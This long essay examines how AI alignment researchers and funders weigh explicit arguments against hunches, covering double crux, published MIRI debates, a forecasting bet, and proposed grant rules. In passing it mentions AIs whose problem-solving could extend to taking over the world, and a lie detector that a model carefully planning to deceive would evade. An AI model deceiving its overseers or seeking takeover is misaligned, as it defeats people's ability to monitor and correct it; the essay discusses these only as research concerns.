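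Another defender of the technique suggested that people with many reasons should discuss whichever one would move them most, even if it wouldn't make them change sides. The critic thought this was sensible but no longer double crux. Good philosophers already do something like it. They each offer their strongest considerations, start with those that would shift their views most, and move on when a topic stops being productive.

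Sabien said he would value the technique highly if people could find double cruxes in 40% to 70% of disagreements, and would lean towards dropping it at 10% to 25%. The 49% from the questionnaires is in the higher range, but the participants picked their own topics and judged for themselves what counted as a double crux. The philosophers' version is probably safer for funders. Applicants who have to name a crux may invent one, but they can honestly say which considerations weigh most, and roughly how much, even if there are a dozen.

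### A published search for cruxes

In September 2021, MIRI began hosting conversations on the chat platform Discord between Yudkowsky and researchers who were less pessimistic about AI than he was. MIRI later published the complete transcripts. Ngo and Yudkowsky talked first, while Nate Soares of MIRI moderated and other researchers read along.

Ngo was more optimistic partly because he expected AIs to do much of the work of alignment before they became dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to do that work would already be extremely dangerous. Sixteen minutes into the conversation, Ngo said this seemed like a crux for him.

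Yudkowsky also said what would change his own priorities. If someone could save the world just by having an AI output a machine-checkable proof of a theorem, he would want to pursue that first, because an AI might become superhuman at proving theorems without pursuing goals in the wider world. But he couldn't think of any proof that would save the world. Ngo thought of alignment as a particularly hard scientific problem, and hoped that an AI could solve such problems without being much more dangerous than a theorem-prover. Yudkowsky thought an AI that did science would be a lot more dangerous, because it would have to model the real world and perhaps plan experiments in it. They had narrowed their disagreement a lot in a couple of hours.

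Ngo and Yudkowsky got stuck when Ngo asked for the theory behind Yudkowsky's answer. Yudkowsky believes that the mental patterns needed to solve hard problems are very close to those needed to take over the world, much as anyone who learns to drive red cars can also drive blue ones. When Ngo asked him to describe these patterns, Yudkowsky said that he had had little luck explaining them, and that people might need to do homework exercises he hadn't worked out how to write. Yudkowsky founded the community that promotes explicit reasoning, but on this point he was in much the same position as the applicant, sure of something central and unable to explain it.

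In their second published conversation, Yudkowsky and Ngo disagreed about what counts as evidence. Yudkowsky relied on expected utility theory, which describes agents as choosing by how much they want each outcome and how likely they think it is. Ngo asked what the theory had successfully predicted in advance. Yudkowsky answered that it predicts, for instance, that people will want some things more than others. He compared this to evolutionary psychology, which he said gets no credit from critics for predicting that people will enjoy orgasms, because they already knew that. He also argued that only two general problem-solvers are available to study, natural selection and humans, so people have to reason from what they have already seen of them. Ngo replied that it is very easy to overrate an elegant theory that fits old data, and that advance predictions are about the only reliable protection.

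Soares suggested Ngo and Yudkowsky might have found a "meta-crux" about which conclusions people may draw from which observations. Double crux has no obvious next step at that point, because any evidence one person offered would have to meet the other's standard. People can sometimes get further by asking what experiences led each of them to their view before they had a theory to defend it with, or by going back to particular cases. Yudkowsky wanted to hear Ngo's specific ideas and try to refute them one at a time, and in the first conversation Ngo had suggested comparing predictions about the next few years of AI. Ngo soon said the format was reaching diminishing returns. Yudkowsky blamed digressions into abstractions, but Ngo wasn't so sure, because some of the abstractions seemed to matter a lot.

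Ngo later told Filan that the conversations had changed his mind about two things. Explaining his hopes for AI governance had shown him how little detail they contained, and he had started a research agenda to fill it in. He had also underestimated how far Yudkowsky's position depended on a few deep abstractions that fit together. Ngo, Rohin Shah and others had tried hard to find a specific argument about utility functions in Yudkowsky's writing, and had basically failed. Ngo now thought that there was no precise argument to find, and that utility functions were a pointer towards a theory nobody had yet worked out. If he is right, it isn't surprising that the search for a crux stalled, because a crux has to be a belief that people can examine by itself.

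### A bet on the maths olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether AI would improve fairly smoothly or in sudden jumps, and Christiano pressed for predictions. In a conversation with Yudkowsky and Cotra, he asked Yudkowsky what a graph of chess engine quality over time would look like, and whether the arrival of neural networks would show up as a jump.

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found something to disagree about in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold medal standard in one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%. They bet credibility, which Christiano measured in bits. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit for having given that result twice the probability Christiano did. If none did, Christiano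 would gain about an eighth of a bit for having given the correct outcome 92% to Yudkowsky's 84%.

Christiano also wrote down how a gold medal would change his other beliefs. He might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. Anyone could then check whether he made these changes.

In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Even this fairly precise bet had an ambiguous deadline. On *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a public prediction market about it, Christiano had to explain that the original discussion had mentioned both "by the end of 2025" and "before the 2025 contest", and that he had meant the latter. The market resolved to yes and Christiano confirmed the result, so Yudkowsky won his bit.

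The bet did much less to settle their argument about whether progress is continuous. Christiano had said beforehand that it had little bearing on that question and mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Many other questions did bear on it, but the two hadn't found one on which their predictions differed. One reader commented that by this stage they had lost track of the models behind the disagreement. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the result was weak evidence even about AI's progress in mathematics, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do and the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved by then. Like Ruth and Oskar, Christiano and Yudkowsky could test a smaller disagreement in time, but not their main one.

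### What an audience changes

Yudkowsky thinks an audience led him astray when he debated the economist Robin Hanson in 2008 about how quickly AI might become powerful. He told Ngo that the people nodding along to Hanson had swayed him, and that he had concentrated on how Hanson might be right and how to persuade the listeners. He gave too little thought to the possibility that the truth lay even further from Hanson's view than his own did. He now thinks it did, because AI became much more capable just by using more computing power.

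Readers can also mistake the topics of a published conversation for the speaker's cruxes. Yudkowsky asked people who summarised his exchange with Ngo not to call any particular point his "main idea". He says he spends most time on whatever the other person finds hard to accept, which varies by listener. But a written record also let him correct misunderstandings. Ngo had written in his summary that alignment techniques would fall far short, and Yudkowsky had him add "on our current trajectory" because he was not predicting inevitable failure.

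Some reasons may be too dangerous to publish. In another of the conversations, with Soares and Ngo, Yudkowsky described a dilemma about theories of how to make AI more capable. If such a theory is true, sharing it could help someone build a dangerous system, and if it is false, no sound argument can rest on it. A researcher in this position can't reveal every crux, even if they are willing to be corrected. But someone with no good argument could say the same thing, and outsiders would have trouble telling the difference.

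Grant applicants have a more ordinary reason not to say what would change their minds. Sabien's method assumes that both people want to find the truth and won't use each other's openness to win. An applicant competing for money can't count on that, and naming a crux incurs Van Nostrand's tax on legibility. If funders want honest cruxes, they must give applicants credit for naming them, even when the answer counts against the project and the applicant drops it.

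## The case for research led by hunches

An applicant who is willing to name a crux may not have one. People who defend explicit reasoning see this as a gap in the application. Researchers who defend hunches reply that experts often can't say what their judgment is based on. Some of these researchers argue from how experts think, some from which researchers get paid, and some from how new sciences begin. A reader can accept any of these arguments without the others.

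### What AlphaGo could explain about a move

The argument about experts comes mainly from Kulveit. He leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, which works on the mathematics of systems made up of people and AIs (Filan 2024, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*). In *Limits to Legibility*, Kulveit imagines demanding transparent reasoning from AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016.

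AlphaGo combines a search with a neural network. The search works through possible continuations of the game, each of which anyone can read as a series of board positions. It can't follow every continuation to the end, so the network supplies something like a feeling about how promising a position is. That feeling comes from a huge number of past games, and nobody can trace it to particular ones. You could therefore see which moves AlphaGo had considered but not why it favoured the positions they led to, and Kulveit considers that reason the most important part.

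Kulveit thinks human experts work much as AlphaGo does. They can write out some of their steps, but their mastery often consists of something like a well-trained network that they can't inspect. He adds that people often seem to reach a conclusion by one mental process and justify it by another. A programmer could make AlphaGo do this too, by having it display a few sequences of moves that happened to agree with the network's evaluation. The moves might convince you, but you would understand very little about how the program had evaluated the position.

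If this is right, a strong norm of legibility pressures people to make up arguments for judgments they can't explain. It also makes them worse at their work, just as a Go grandmaster would play worse if he had to choose the moves he could best justify. Psychologists have found a similar effect in some laboratory tasks. People may also throw away a good judgment because someone has refuted a bad argument for it.

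Kulveit illustrates the last danger with a conversation about Getting Things Done, a popular system for organising tasks. Someone feels that teaching the system to a certain person wouldn't help. When a friend asks why, they mention a Twitter thread about similar techniques failing to replicate and another about over-organised people being less creative. The friend says those studies are pretty weak, and the first person gives in. But the feeling came from meeting about a hundred people on courses, not from the studies, and the friend hasn't said anything about those people. A listener would probably think the conversation had gone well, since one person raised a fair objection and the other accepted it.

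The example works only if the feeling was worth keeping. Kulveit supposes that similar feelings had proved right more than half the time, but how impressive that is depends on how often such systems fail anyway. If 60% of people give them up within a few months, someone who always predicted failure would be right 60% of the time without knowing anything about the person. One commenter also thought the first speaker could have said more by imagining the person using the system and describing what they expected to go wrong, such as two good weeks followed by a collapse. The friend could have checked that prediction later.

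Kulveit thinks society as a whole would benefit from somewhat more transparent reasoning, and that some people should specialise in it, but he doubts it is a good goal for everyone in the rationalist community. In a later review of his own post, he went further and suggested that replacing smart intuitions with explicit arguments may be the most common cause of that community's problems, though he gave no examples.

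### Practice without a final score

AlphaGo's evaluations of Go positions deserve trust because of how DeepMind trained it. The company reported in 2016 that it had trained the program's evaluation network on about 30 million positions, each taken from a different game that AlphaGo had played against itself and labeled with the winner. A researcher who finds out four times a year whether an idea worked will have only 80 results after two decades, few of which show whether the idea made AI safer.

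A commenter on *Limits to Legibility* made a similar objection about human Go players. Grandmasters have won and lost many games, so outsiders can check that they are good, and they have had many chances to correct their instincts. In AI safety, the commenter saw few ways to check a gut feeling except turning it into an argument or prediction that others can assess.

Another commenter, a chess player, described what happens when a chess engine recommends a puzzling move. The player tries a different move and the engine beats it, which shows that the recommended move was better even though the engine gives no explanation. Others pointed out that feedback in Go can be slow, because a hundred moves may pass before anyone sees why a move was good. But the game ends, and the players can agree on who won.

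A reply in the same discussion argued that people can check past work on AI safety too, though less easily. For example, they can look up how often Yudkowsky was among the first to make a good, non-trivial argument about AI. This answers the complaint that there is nothing to check. But arguments are the part of his work that others can follow and assess, so a good record of making them is only weak evidence that he is right when he can't give an argument.

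Kulveit's main example from alignment raises another doubt about relying on taste. He thinks the differences between Christiano and Yudkowsky, who have both spent more than a decade on AI safety, often come from taste, which affects how much weight each gives to an argument. He compares a newcomer to a Go novice watching two grandmasters disagree about a board, except that Christiano and Yudkowsky can't settle their disagreement by playing each other, because in a sense they are on the same side. But if their intuitions about the same question conflict, at least one of them has poor intuitions about it after all that practice. A newcomer can therefore conclude that a decade of experience doesn't guarantee good taste, even without knowing whose is better.

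The comparison with AlphaGo also supports explicit reasoning more than Kulveit suggests. He points out in a footnote that the policy network of AlphaZero, a later program, doesn't use tree search when playing. Such a network can play alone, but much less well. In 2017, DeepMind published Elo ratings, which measure playing strength, for AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. The full program scored 5,185 and its network without search scored 3,055, so the network would almost never beat the full program. DeepMind had also trained the network to predict the moves that the search selected, so the search improved the network's intuition as well as the full program's play.

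By analogy with AlphaGo, a researcher who works through the consequences of a hunch might make better decisions now and have better hunches later. Kulveit could fairly reply that AlphaGo's search isn't meant to persuade anyone. The analogy supports thinking a hunch through, but gives no particular reason to explain that thinking to a grant committee.

### Who stays with a hard problem

Researchers with excellent judgment still need an income. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth makes an argument about which researchers stay in the field. In his parable, Alice is honest about her lack of progress and Bob works in good faith, but when she leaves and he stays, the field loses someone who understood why a hard problem was hard.

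To see how strong this effect could be, suppose 100 researchers start on a hard problem and 100 on an easier one, and each year half of those on the hard problem leave but only a tenth of those on the easier one. After three years, 12 or 13 people are still working on the hard problem and about 73 on the easier one. Most mentors and reviewers now work on the easier problem, so newcomers are likely to choose it too. This can happen without anyone deciding that the easier problem matters more. Requiring a theory of impact could make the imbalance worse, because researchers on the hard problem are less likely to be able to describe their next step.

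Wentworth wants to recruit people with roughly the technical skills of a physics PhD, because someone who knows a lot of applied mathematics is more likely to notice when a hard problem resembles one they can already solve. He also wants these recruits to form a community mostly separate from the current field. One commenter, a physics doctoral student, seemed to fit the description. The student had repeatedly started projects with too little background and worked them out, but had no concrete ideas for alignment research. They worried that applying to MATS, a mentoring programme, would lead them into the easy, visible problems that Wentworth complains about.

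In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, TsviBT (2025), who spent about a decade on these problems, warns newcomers that the most important ones tend to be illegible. People who work on them are therefore less likely to get funding, jobs, mentors and collaborators. TsviBT suggests also doing some more legible work and always keeping a way out. In TsviBT's view, anyone who finds these disadvantages too great should admit it, rather than take a loosely related job and try to believe that it addresses the hard part. TsviBT wrote the advice in a day and says that it comes without evidence.

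In an August 2026 comment on Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), Kulveit gave his own group as an example. At a retreat in early 2023, the group discussed ways to get more out of language models, such as giving them room to write down their thoughts. These ideas seemed likely to speed up AI progress, so the group published nothing about them and kept working on a theory of agents composed of other agents. It then struggled to keep people and get funding. Kulveit thinks that if the group had pursued the language model ideas, it might have grown and made its members richer and more famous.

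Wentworth replied that funding trouble is far better than helping cause human extinction. Kulveit doubted that most people could keep making such sacrifices. His account is useful because few groups describe the work they chose not to do. But it is one leader's recollection, and a group can struggle for money for many other reasons.

An organisation can sometimes form around speculative work. In June 2026, *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported on Sequent, a new nonprofit that aims to pursue several under-resourced approaches to aligning superintelligent AI. Its founders came from the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, which works on alignment theory. In *Sequent*, Irving, Alex HT and colleagues described it as a large organisation that would make theoretical and empirical bets, and acknowledged that all of them could fail. But backers could judge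 Geoffrey Irving on his earlier AI work at OpenAI and DeepMind, while the applicant with the question about shifting concepts has no such record.

Wentworth's argument explains how a field could fill up with easy problems. It doesn't show that the neglected problems are the important ones, or that the people who left them would have solved them. One later reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* thought much of what Wentworth criticised was sensible prioritisation by tractability. If Bob has a 5% chance of a useful result and Alice has a 0.1% chance, her problem has to matter 50 times as much as his to justify the same effort.

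Leo Gao, who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, used the history of AI to argue against Wentworth. Many older researchers in language and vision insisted that neural networks learned only the surface of language and so made no progress towards real intelligence. That view became harder to hold as the networks improved. Gao recalled that when GPT-2 wrote a story about unicorns, nobody really knew whether this was a first step towards general AI or a passing amusement. People who dismiss today's alignment experiments as superficial could be making the same mistake as the older researchers.

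Wentworth agreed that most work in any field is bad, but complained that in alignment the bad work spreads best. He proposed judging a result by whether it would still be relevant once researchers had solved the rest of the problem, including parts that might change everything else. Gao and Wentworth both thought interpretability might pass this test, though Wentworth thought it would need about ten times as long as the field seems to have. Other people can apply the test and argue about the answers, so Wentworth isn't simply asking funders to trust his taste.

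Funders who stop rewarding visible output still need some way to choose whom to fund. Gao argues in *leogao's Shortform* that more effort on alignment, even by AIs, won't help much if nobody can tell which research is good. A fund meant to support researchers like Alice would also attract people who had been stuck for just as long but had learned much less.

### Concepts before plans

Some defenders of hunches think the field is too young for theories of impact because it still lacks the concepts to state them. Ngo recounts in *What just happened?* that in 2015 Soares explained MIRI's research by asking what people would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". If they couldn't solve the simple version either, they were probably confused about the problem itself, and better engineering wouldn't help.

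MIRI hoped to bring alignment to a point similar to the one computer chess reached in 1950, when the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a computer could choose moves by searching ahead. With unlimited computing power, a machine could have played perfectly that way. Engineers didn't build a machine that beat the world champion in a match until 1997, but after Shannon they at least knew what they were trying to compute.

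Yudkowsky defended this approach in a 2018 dialogue about people who can build rockets but haven't discovered Newton's laws or calculus. One of them studies how to fire a cannonball so fast that it circles the Earth forever. The aim is to stop being confused about how things move in space, and the researcher keeps telling a sceptic not to look for a direct link between this work and a moon landing. The story is persuasive partly because its readers know that Newton's laws exist, but nobody knows whether alignment has anything like them.

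Ngo and commenters debated this under the first essay in his series. One commenter doubted that intelligence was simple enough for theories like those in physics. Ngo answered that motion must have looked just as messy before Newton, life before Darwin, and mathematical thinking before Turing. People can't easily distinguish a messy subject from one they don't yet understand. Ngo conceded that some fields have stayed messy, but another commenter said that only a few people have seriously looked for a simple theory of intelligence, while enormous effort has gone into improving neural networks.

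A more sceptical commenter had supplied the main result of an early paper in agent foundations, the field the applicant wants to work in, which studies idealised agents mathematically. They didn't think the field had much to do with aligning the AIs companies are building now. They called it an extremely fun area of mathematics and philosophy, and left it to others to decide whether it deserved money. This is fairly strong testimony, because people who helped start a field usually have reasons to exaggerate its usefulness.

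The best-known stories of curiosity leading to important research come from physics. Richard Feynman recalled that when he felt too burnt out for important problems, he worked out the motion of a plate he had seen wobbling in a cafeteria, just for fun. This led him back to the work that won him a Nobel Prize. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Thomas Kuhn observed that social scientists often defend their choice of problem by its importance to society, while natural scientists hardly ever do, and he suggested that natural scientists solve problems faster.

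Kuhn's explanation is awkward for Wentworth, however. Kuhn thought natural scientists do well partly because they are free to choose problems they have the tools to solve. On that view, a fund shouldn't ask Alice or Bob for a theory of impact, but it should probably expect more from Bob. Another reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* liked the post but thought people could do great alignment work by following well-developed curiosity and taste, without trying to solve the whole problem directly. Wentworth and this reviewer would both protect researchers from pressure to publish, but Wentworth wants researchers to confront the hardest part of the problem.

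TsviBT compares alignment to reaching the Moon from the technology of ancient Greece. In this analogy, most current research is like making nicer sketches of the Moon with the naked eye. Some interpretability work is like learning to grind lenses, which might eventually help, and most agent foundations work is like mathematicians playing around until, after a very long time, they arrive at calculus. TsviBT thinks the field lacks a method that would get there within a century, and doesn't know what that method is or of anyone who does. When a commenter suggested a public debate with an agent foundations researcher, TsviBT was willing but warned that cruxes would be especially hard to find, because the position was "basically just a guess about methodology about theory".

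Ngo distrusts theories of impact for a different reason. He thinks the future could go in so many ways that researchers can almost always imagine one in which their favourite project helps. He would rather judge research by whether it aims at deep scientific understanding and whether the people doing it have integrity. Yet he also wants people to state the cruxes behind their more complicated decisions, and to say publicly when a crux has failed or changed. On this view, researchers would not have to explain how their work will have an impact, but they would still have to explain what might make them stop.

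### Starting from nothing

This advice can mislead newcomers. In *rant on LW culture about how to do research*, someone who had recently started an alignment programme described reading Yudkowsky's remark about working things out from "the null string", a programmer's term for empty input. They had also read that most researchers avoid the hard problems in favour of safe ones that will produce a paper. They concluded that they ought to sit down and work out how to align a superintelligence, but in practice they did nothing or worked on something only loosely related.

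The writer thought this culture discouraged people from reading earlier work, choosing projects of a manageable size, learning from experiments, and practising on easier versions of a problem. The alignment researchers they later met did all of these things and made modest progress. The writer said that the discouraging ideas were bad interpretations of what Yudkowsky and others had written, and that the originals contained real insights. But what newcomers commonly take from a culture can do harm even if its founders meant something else.

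A researcher whom MIRI had supported made the same complaint about it in a comment on *The Field of AI Alignment*, saying that hubris had kept it from engaging enough with earlier research. This researcher considers the broad goals of agent foundations essential to any serious approach to alignment. Another commenter quoted Connor Leahy, co-founder of the AI safety company Conjecture, on how bad people are at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. A reply to the newcomer's rant also noted that physicists who pursue theory when they can't get data have a poor record, although theory has been critically important to physics.

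People who defend long periods of unproductive thought often point out that Darwin and Einstein went for years without publishable results on their main questions. But both men had colleagues to whom they could explain an unfinished idea. Darwin sent at least 7,591 letters in his lifetime and Einstein more than 14,500, though a commenter who cited these figures didn't know how many of the letters were technical. Einstein also had help with general relativity from his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician. A researcher who can't yet persuade a fund could still try to explain the idea clearly to a friend.

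One defender replied to the newcomer that people can read everything available and still think for themselves. Experiments are crucial when they are possible, but when they aren't, switching to a different problem doesn't solve the original one. That is true, but it doesn't show that someone who keeps working on the original problem will solve it.

TsviBT's advice is open to some of the same criticism. TsviBT tells researchers to study what others have learned while deferring to them as little as possible, but recommends little reading beyond Yudkowsky's less mathematical work, on the grounds that nobody has written down what the important problems are. A newcomer who followed this advice could easily spend a year rediscovering an idea that an economist or a biologist had already tested.

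### Trying to break one's own ideas

People can also use illegibility as an excuse. A commenter on *Limits to Legibility* who mostly agreed with Kulveit worried about people who make themselves immune to criticism by switching defences. They answer complaints about unclear reasoning by appealing to their intuition and track record, but when someone points out that the record is poor, they say that past mistakes don't matter and critics must engage with the argument.

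TsviBT asks researchers to be much harder on themselves than that. They should come up with ideas for alignment and then doubt each one until they find the fundamental reason it can't work. They should also notice when they hope an idea is good because it would bring them collaborators, recognition or money. TsviBT writes that people who can't do this won't contribute much to the hard parts of the problem, but adds that this doesn't mean crushing ideas before they have had time to develop.

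The main exercise is a game called Builder/Breaker, in which someone proposes a way to make a safe AI and then tries to show how it would fail. TsviBT tells beginners to break about five proposals, do something else for a while, then build one or two of their own and break those too. TsviBT advises them to start with complete proposals, because someone who works on a single component may move the difficulty into a part they aren't looking at. When a proposal fails, they should draw a general lesson, such as "no proposal can work unless it does X", and then look for a counterexample to it.

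Suppose the applicant proposes that an AI should ask its developers for help whenever its concepts change. As the breaker, they would notice that the AI must first recognise the change, and that it might do so using the concepts that have just changed. They might then guess that every workable proposal needs some way to detect such changes from outside the AI. They still couldn't explain why the question feels central, but they would have a specific claim for a reviewer to attack.

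The applicant doing the exercise must still judge when a proposal has really failed, which is what Wentworth and the reader who defended Bob's work on debate disagreed about. An applicant who gives up too easily will throw away good ideas and take the many failures as proof that the problem is deep.

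## Rules between the two positions

An applicant who can't defend a hunch may still be able to say where it came from, when they expect to have reasons for it, or what they would measure first. Many people in this debate would settle for an answer like that. They don't want funders to reward confidence alone or to demand a finished argument from everyone.

### Describing the judge instead of the argument

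Kulveit thinks people should feel free to rely on judgments they can't explain, as long as they say what experience those judgments come from. A Go player who can't explain a feeling about a position can still say "I played at the national level," which helps a listener decide how seriously to take the feeling.

He rewrites his conversation about Getting Things Done to show what he means. In the better version, the person with doubts admits they can't really explain their doubts, but mentions the hundred people from the courses and how often similar feelings have proved right.

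The friend can now ask useful questions, such as how many of the hundred tried the system and whether anyone checked on them six months later. If the speaker met most of them once over lunch, the feeling deserves little weight.

An alignment researcher could write a similar statement about a choice of project. If the applicant with the question about shifting concepts had kept notes, the statement might read: "I can't explain why this question seems central. I think the feeling comes from two years of reading and from trying to extend twelve alignment proposals. Before each attempt, I wrote down whether I expected to get stuck. I expected to get stuck on eight, and did on six of them. I expected the other four to go well, and three did. I have never tested my feelings about which questions matter most."

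The applicant was right nine times out of twelve. But seven of the attempts got stuck, so always predicting failure would have been right seven times. Predicting failure for eight attempts chosen at random would do at least as well as the applicant about 15% of the time. With a record twice as long and the same proportions, that chance would be about 3%. The notes are therefore modest evidence of skill, though they give a reviewer more evidence than the abandoned analogy did. The last sentence is the most important, because the fund wants to know whether the question matters, and the record only shows that the applicant has some feel for which ideas will hold up.

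Reviewers can describe their own judgment too. Ruth and Oskar, the two imaginary reviewers, got stuck because the same interview impressed her but not him. If Ruth has supervised ten theorists and Oskar has mostly hired engineers, they might agree to give her impression more weight.

The rule works best for people whose field has corrected them often. It is easy to abuse because people choose which hunches to count, and someone who remembers three good ones and forgets nine bad ones can give a misleading record in good faith. Ten years in the field doesn't show whether someone ever found out they were wrong. Recording predictions with their dates would help with both problems, though newcomers would still have little to report.

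### Asking for reasons later

One commenter on Kulveit's post relies heavily on clear reasoning and track records when writing for strangers, but spends months with close friends working out things none of them can justify yet. Several writers suggest a similar approach to research, in which people ask for reasons only after an idea has had time to develop.

On LessWrong, people often call the two stages babble and prune. The terms come from alkjash's *Babble* (2018), which describes thinking as producing many possibilities with a weak filter and then choosing among them with a strong one. If the strong filter is much better than the supply of ideas, everything you think of sounds bad and you say nothing. According to alkjash, this happens especially to people who read far more than they write. People with no filter have the opposite problem. LessWrong's *Babble and Prune* entry warns against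 both judging ideas too soon and never examining them.

A commenter compared the first problem to training a pair of neural networks, one to generate images and the other to detect fakes. If the second network rejects everything, the first gets no information about which attempts were closer and stops improving. Vague applicants would learn just as little from a fund that sent them all the same rejection letter. However, the evidence for the two-stage picture is mostly alkjash's introspection. One reviewer who thought the picture was basically right also called it a pretty lame way to think and wanted people to learn better ones.

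Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who also made the case for epistemic legibility, wrote *Butterfly Ideas* (2022) about protecting ideas from criticism. Her friends like to test ideas to destruction, so she tells them when an idea is a "butterfly", meaning it is too fragile for that. They can then help her explore it without implying that they agree, or that they would act on it if they did. A start-up she worked for had a similar keyword for discussing a vague worry without having to justify it. People raised problems earlier as a result, including some that would have sunk a project.

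Van Nostrand also describes how much effort this takes. A friend once suggested something that would have required a lot from her. She began to argue, the friend snapped at her, and they had a long talk about the friend's goals instead. Within a week all her objections had proved correct, and they dropped the plan. She was glad to have learned what the friend wanted, but says the effort was worthwhile only because they were so close. With anyone else she would have said "good luck with that", which she considers a perfectly good response. She almost never discusses butterfly ideas in public or in large groups, where people read with half their attention and respond to a simplified version of the idea, as a busy grant committee probably would.

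Neel Nanda, who has supervised more than twenty papers, applies a similar rule to experiments in *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025). After choosing a problem, researchers explore it, then test hypotheses, then write up what they found. While exploring, they don't need a hypothesis and only have to keep learning. Nanda thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they believe they should already have a clear goal. In the write-up, they have to convince a sceptical outsider, which is harder than convincing themselves because the outsider hasn't seen all the evidence. He advises starting the write-up a month before a deadline, since researchers often notice missing experiments as they write. But he warns that people who think about the paper from the beginning may choose questions that look good over ones that matter.

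Funders can also pay in stages. On the earlier figures, a fund that pays everyone in full breaks even if one applicant in 30 has a good idea. Suppose the fund instead pays a quarter of the grant first, asks for a claim that critics can attack, and pays the rest only to those who produce a good one. If 80% of the researchers with good ideas pass this review and 20% of the others do, the fund breaks even when about one applicant in 59 has a good idea. If 80% of both groups pass, it needs about one in 28, which is slightly worse than paying everyone in full. Stages therefore help only if a few months' work makes good ideas easier to recognise.

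Researchers can abuse the rule by keeping an idea in the early stage forever. Google DeepMind's interpretability team sets time limits to prevent this. Its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also suggests pausing every few days to ask what the big idea is, and discussing the results with someone outside the project. Researchers can choose the final test task after seeing what they found. The team accepts that some work, such as designing new kinds of neural network, needs longer than its usual two weeks. Nobody knows how long the question about shifting concepts needs, so the applicant could always ask for another extension, perhaps in good faith.

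### Letting someone else explain

Researchers might not have to explain their choices if someone else did. One LessWrong commenter suggested that researchers follow their curiosity while funders think about theories of change. A fund could pay people who solve open problems in the field even when nobody knows whether the answers will be useful.

The commenter saw a danger in this and gave virology as an example. In their view, virologists are more curious about questions they can study with molecular biology than about how viruses spread through the air, so funders who want to prevent pandemics have to pay for some work that curiosity wouldn't produce. The commenter would also require a theory of change for dangerous experiments and for alignment research likely to make AI much more capable. Another commenter, replying to Ngo, pointed out that curiosity had driven most AI progress until recently,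 and so had helped create the problem alignment researchers are trying to solve.

A funder can justify a set of grants without being able to justify any one of them. Suppose it gives 40 applicants $60,000 each, and each has a one in thirty chance of finding something useful. There is about a 74% chance that at least one of them will. The funder can defend that bet to its donors, but even if its estimate is right, about a quarter of such rounds will produce nothing useful. Donors therefore can't learn much from one round, and a funder with bad judgment could blame luck for years.

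In *Call For Distillers*, Wentworth suggests another way to share the work. He thinks many alignment researchers are mediocre or worse at explaining their ideas, and wants other people to specialise in explaining them. Some of these distillers would explain published work, while others would join a team and regularly write up what it was thinking about and why. Mark Xu, for example, wrote up some of Christiano's ideas. Wentworth himself had taken about two months to turn some rough mathematics into a decent post, and still hadn't written one that properly explained why the result was interesting.

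Distillers can also act as critics. One commenter noted that someone who tries to explain a piece of work may discover that it is wrong. But good explanation takes a lot of skill. A later reviewer complained that contests and training programmes had produced many mediocre distillations, and now flinched on seeing the word "distillation" in a title.

A good distiller could do a lot for a researcher who has reasons but hasn't written them down. But if the researcher has only a feeling, the distiller may write a persuasive argument that has nothing to do with it. Kulveit worries about people doing this to themselves, and a skilled writer would do it more convincingly. The researcher and the funder can also each leave responsibility to the other, with the researcher trusting the funder to have a strategy and the funder trusting the researcher's curiosity.

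### Asking for something concrete

Wentworth can't put into words all the intuitions he uses to judge the alignment projects people ask him about, but he thinks a few principles capture about 80% of the value. One is to operationalise, which means turning a vague idea into something precise enough to prove or test, and he considers this most of the work. His own research on abstraction began with the loose idea of keeping only the information that matters far away, and he spent most of his effort finding a definition that fitted his examples.

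He also describes a project on neural networks made of separate modules. Each module does a lot internally but passes little on to the others, so there should be many ways to change its internals without changing what the network does. A commenter objected that you could say the same about a network with only one module, and another agreed that two modules might leave less freedom, because the outputs have to stay fixed in two places. They found this weakness without discussing why anyone cared about modules. Someone who speaks haltingly but makes a precise claim can do well under this rule, which is probably its main advantage over asking for a justification.

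The applicant might propose training a small model to keep red blocks in a box, then teaching it to treat scarlet and crimson as different colours, to see whether it keeps both kinds in the box or only one. This is a real experiment, but the applicant has chosen in advance how the concept will split, and the original worry was about changes that nobody foresees. If the model handles the colours well, the applicant may drop a good question, or spend a year studying coloured blocks instead.

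Wentworth himself warns that although some people stay abstract for too long, others adopt a convenient definition too early. He wants them to find out which concepts a system actually uses before they measure anything. A commenter added that researchers can become so attached to a neat definition that they stop seeing what it leaves out. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly admit they are about to lie. It would do very well on a test full of such admissions but fail against a model that carefully plans to deceive. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* therefore urges researchers to commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric.

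Researchers also disagree about what counts as too early. *The Shortest Path Between Scylla and Charybdis* contrasts cataloguing the neurons of one language model, which may reveal little about later AIs, with theorising that never connects to a real system. Its author works on a theory of how AIs represent the world. People who expect today's language models to become dangerous soon would call this theory too abstract, and people who think alignment needs much finer control over an AI's design would call it a toy. A funder who asks for more concreteness may therefore be favouring one forecast about AI without saying so.

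### What each rule can tell apart

The rules differ in how well they separate the researcher with unwritten reasons, the one with good judgment, and the one with neither.

| Rule | What someone has to provide | Who provides it | When | Which researchers it can tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the judge | The experience behind a feeling, and how often such feelings were right | The person with the hunch | Whenever others have to rely on it | Good judgment from neither, given a long and honest record |
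| Ask for reasons later | A claim that critics can attack | The researcher | Before large spending or publication | Unwritten reasons from the other two |
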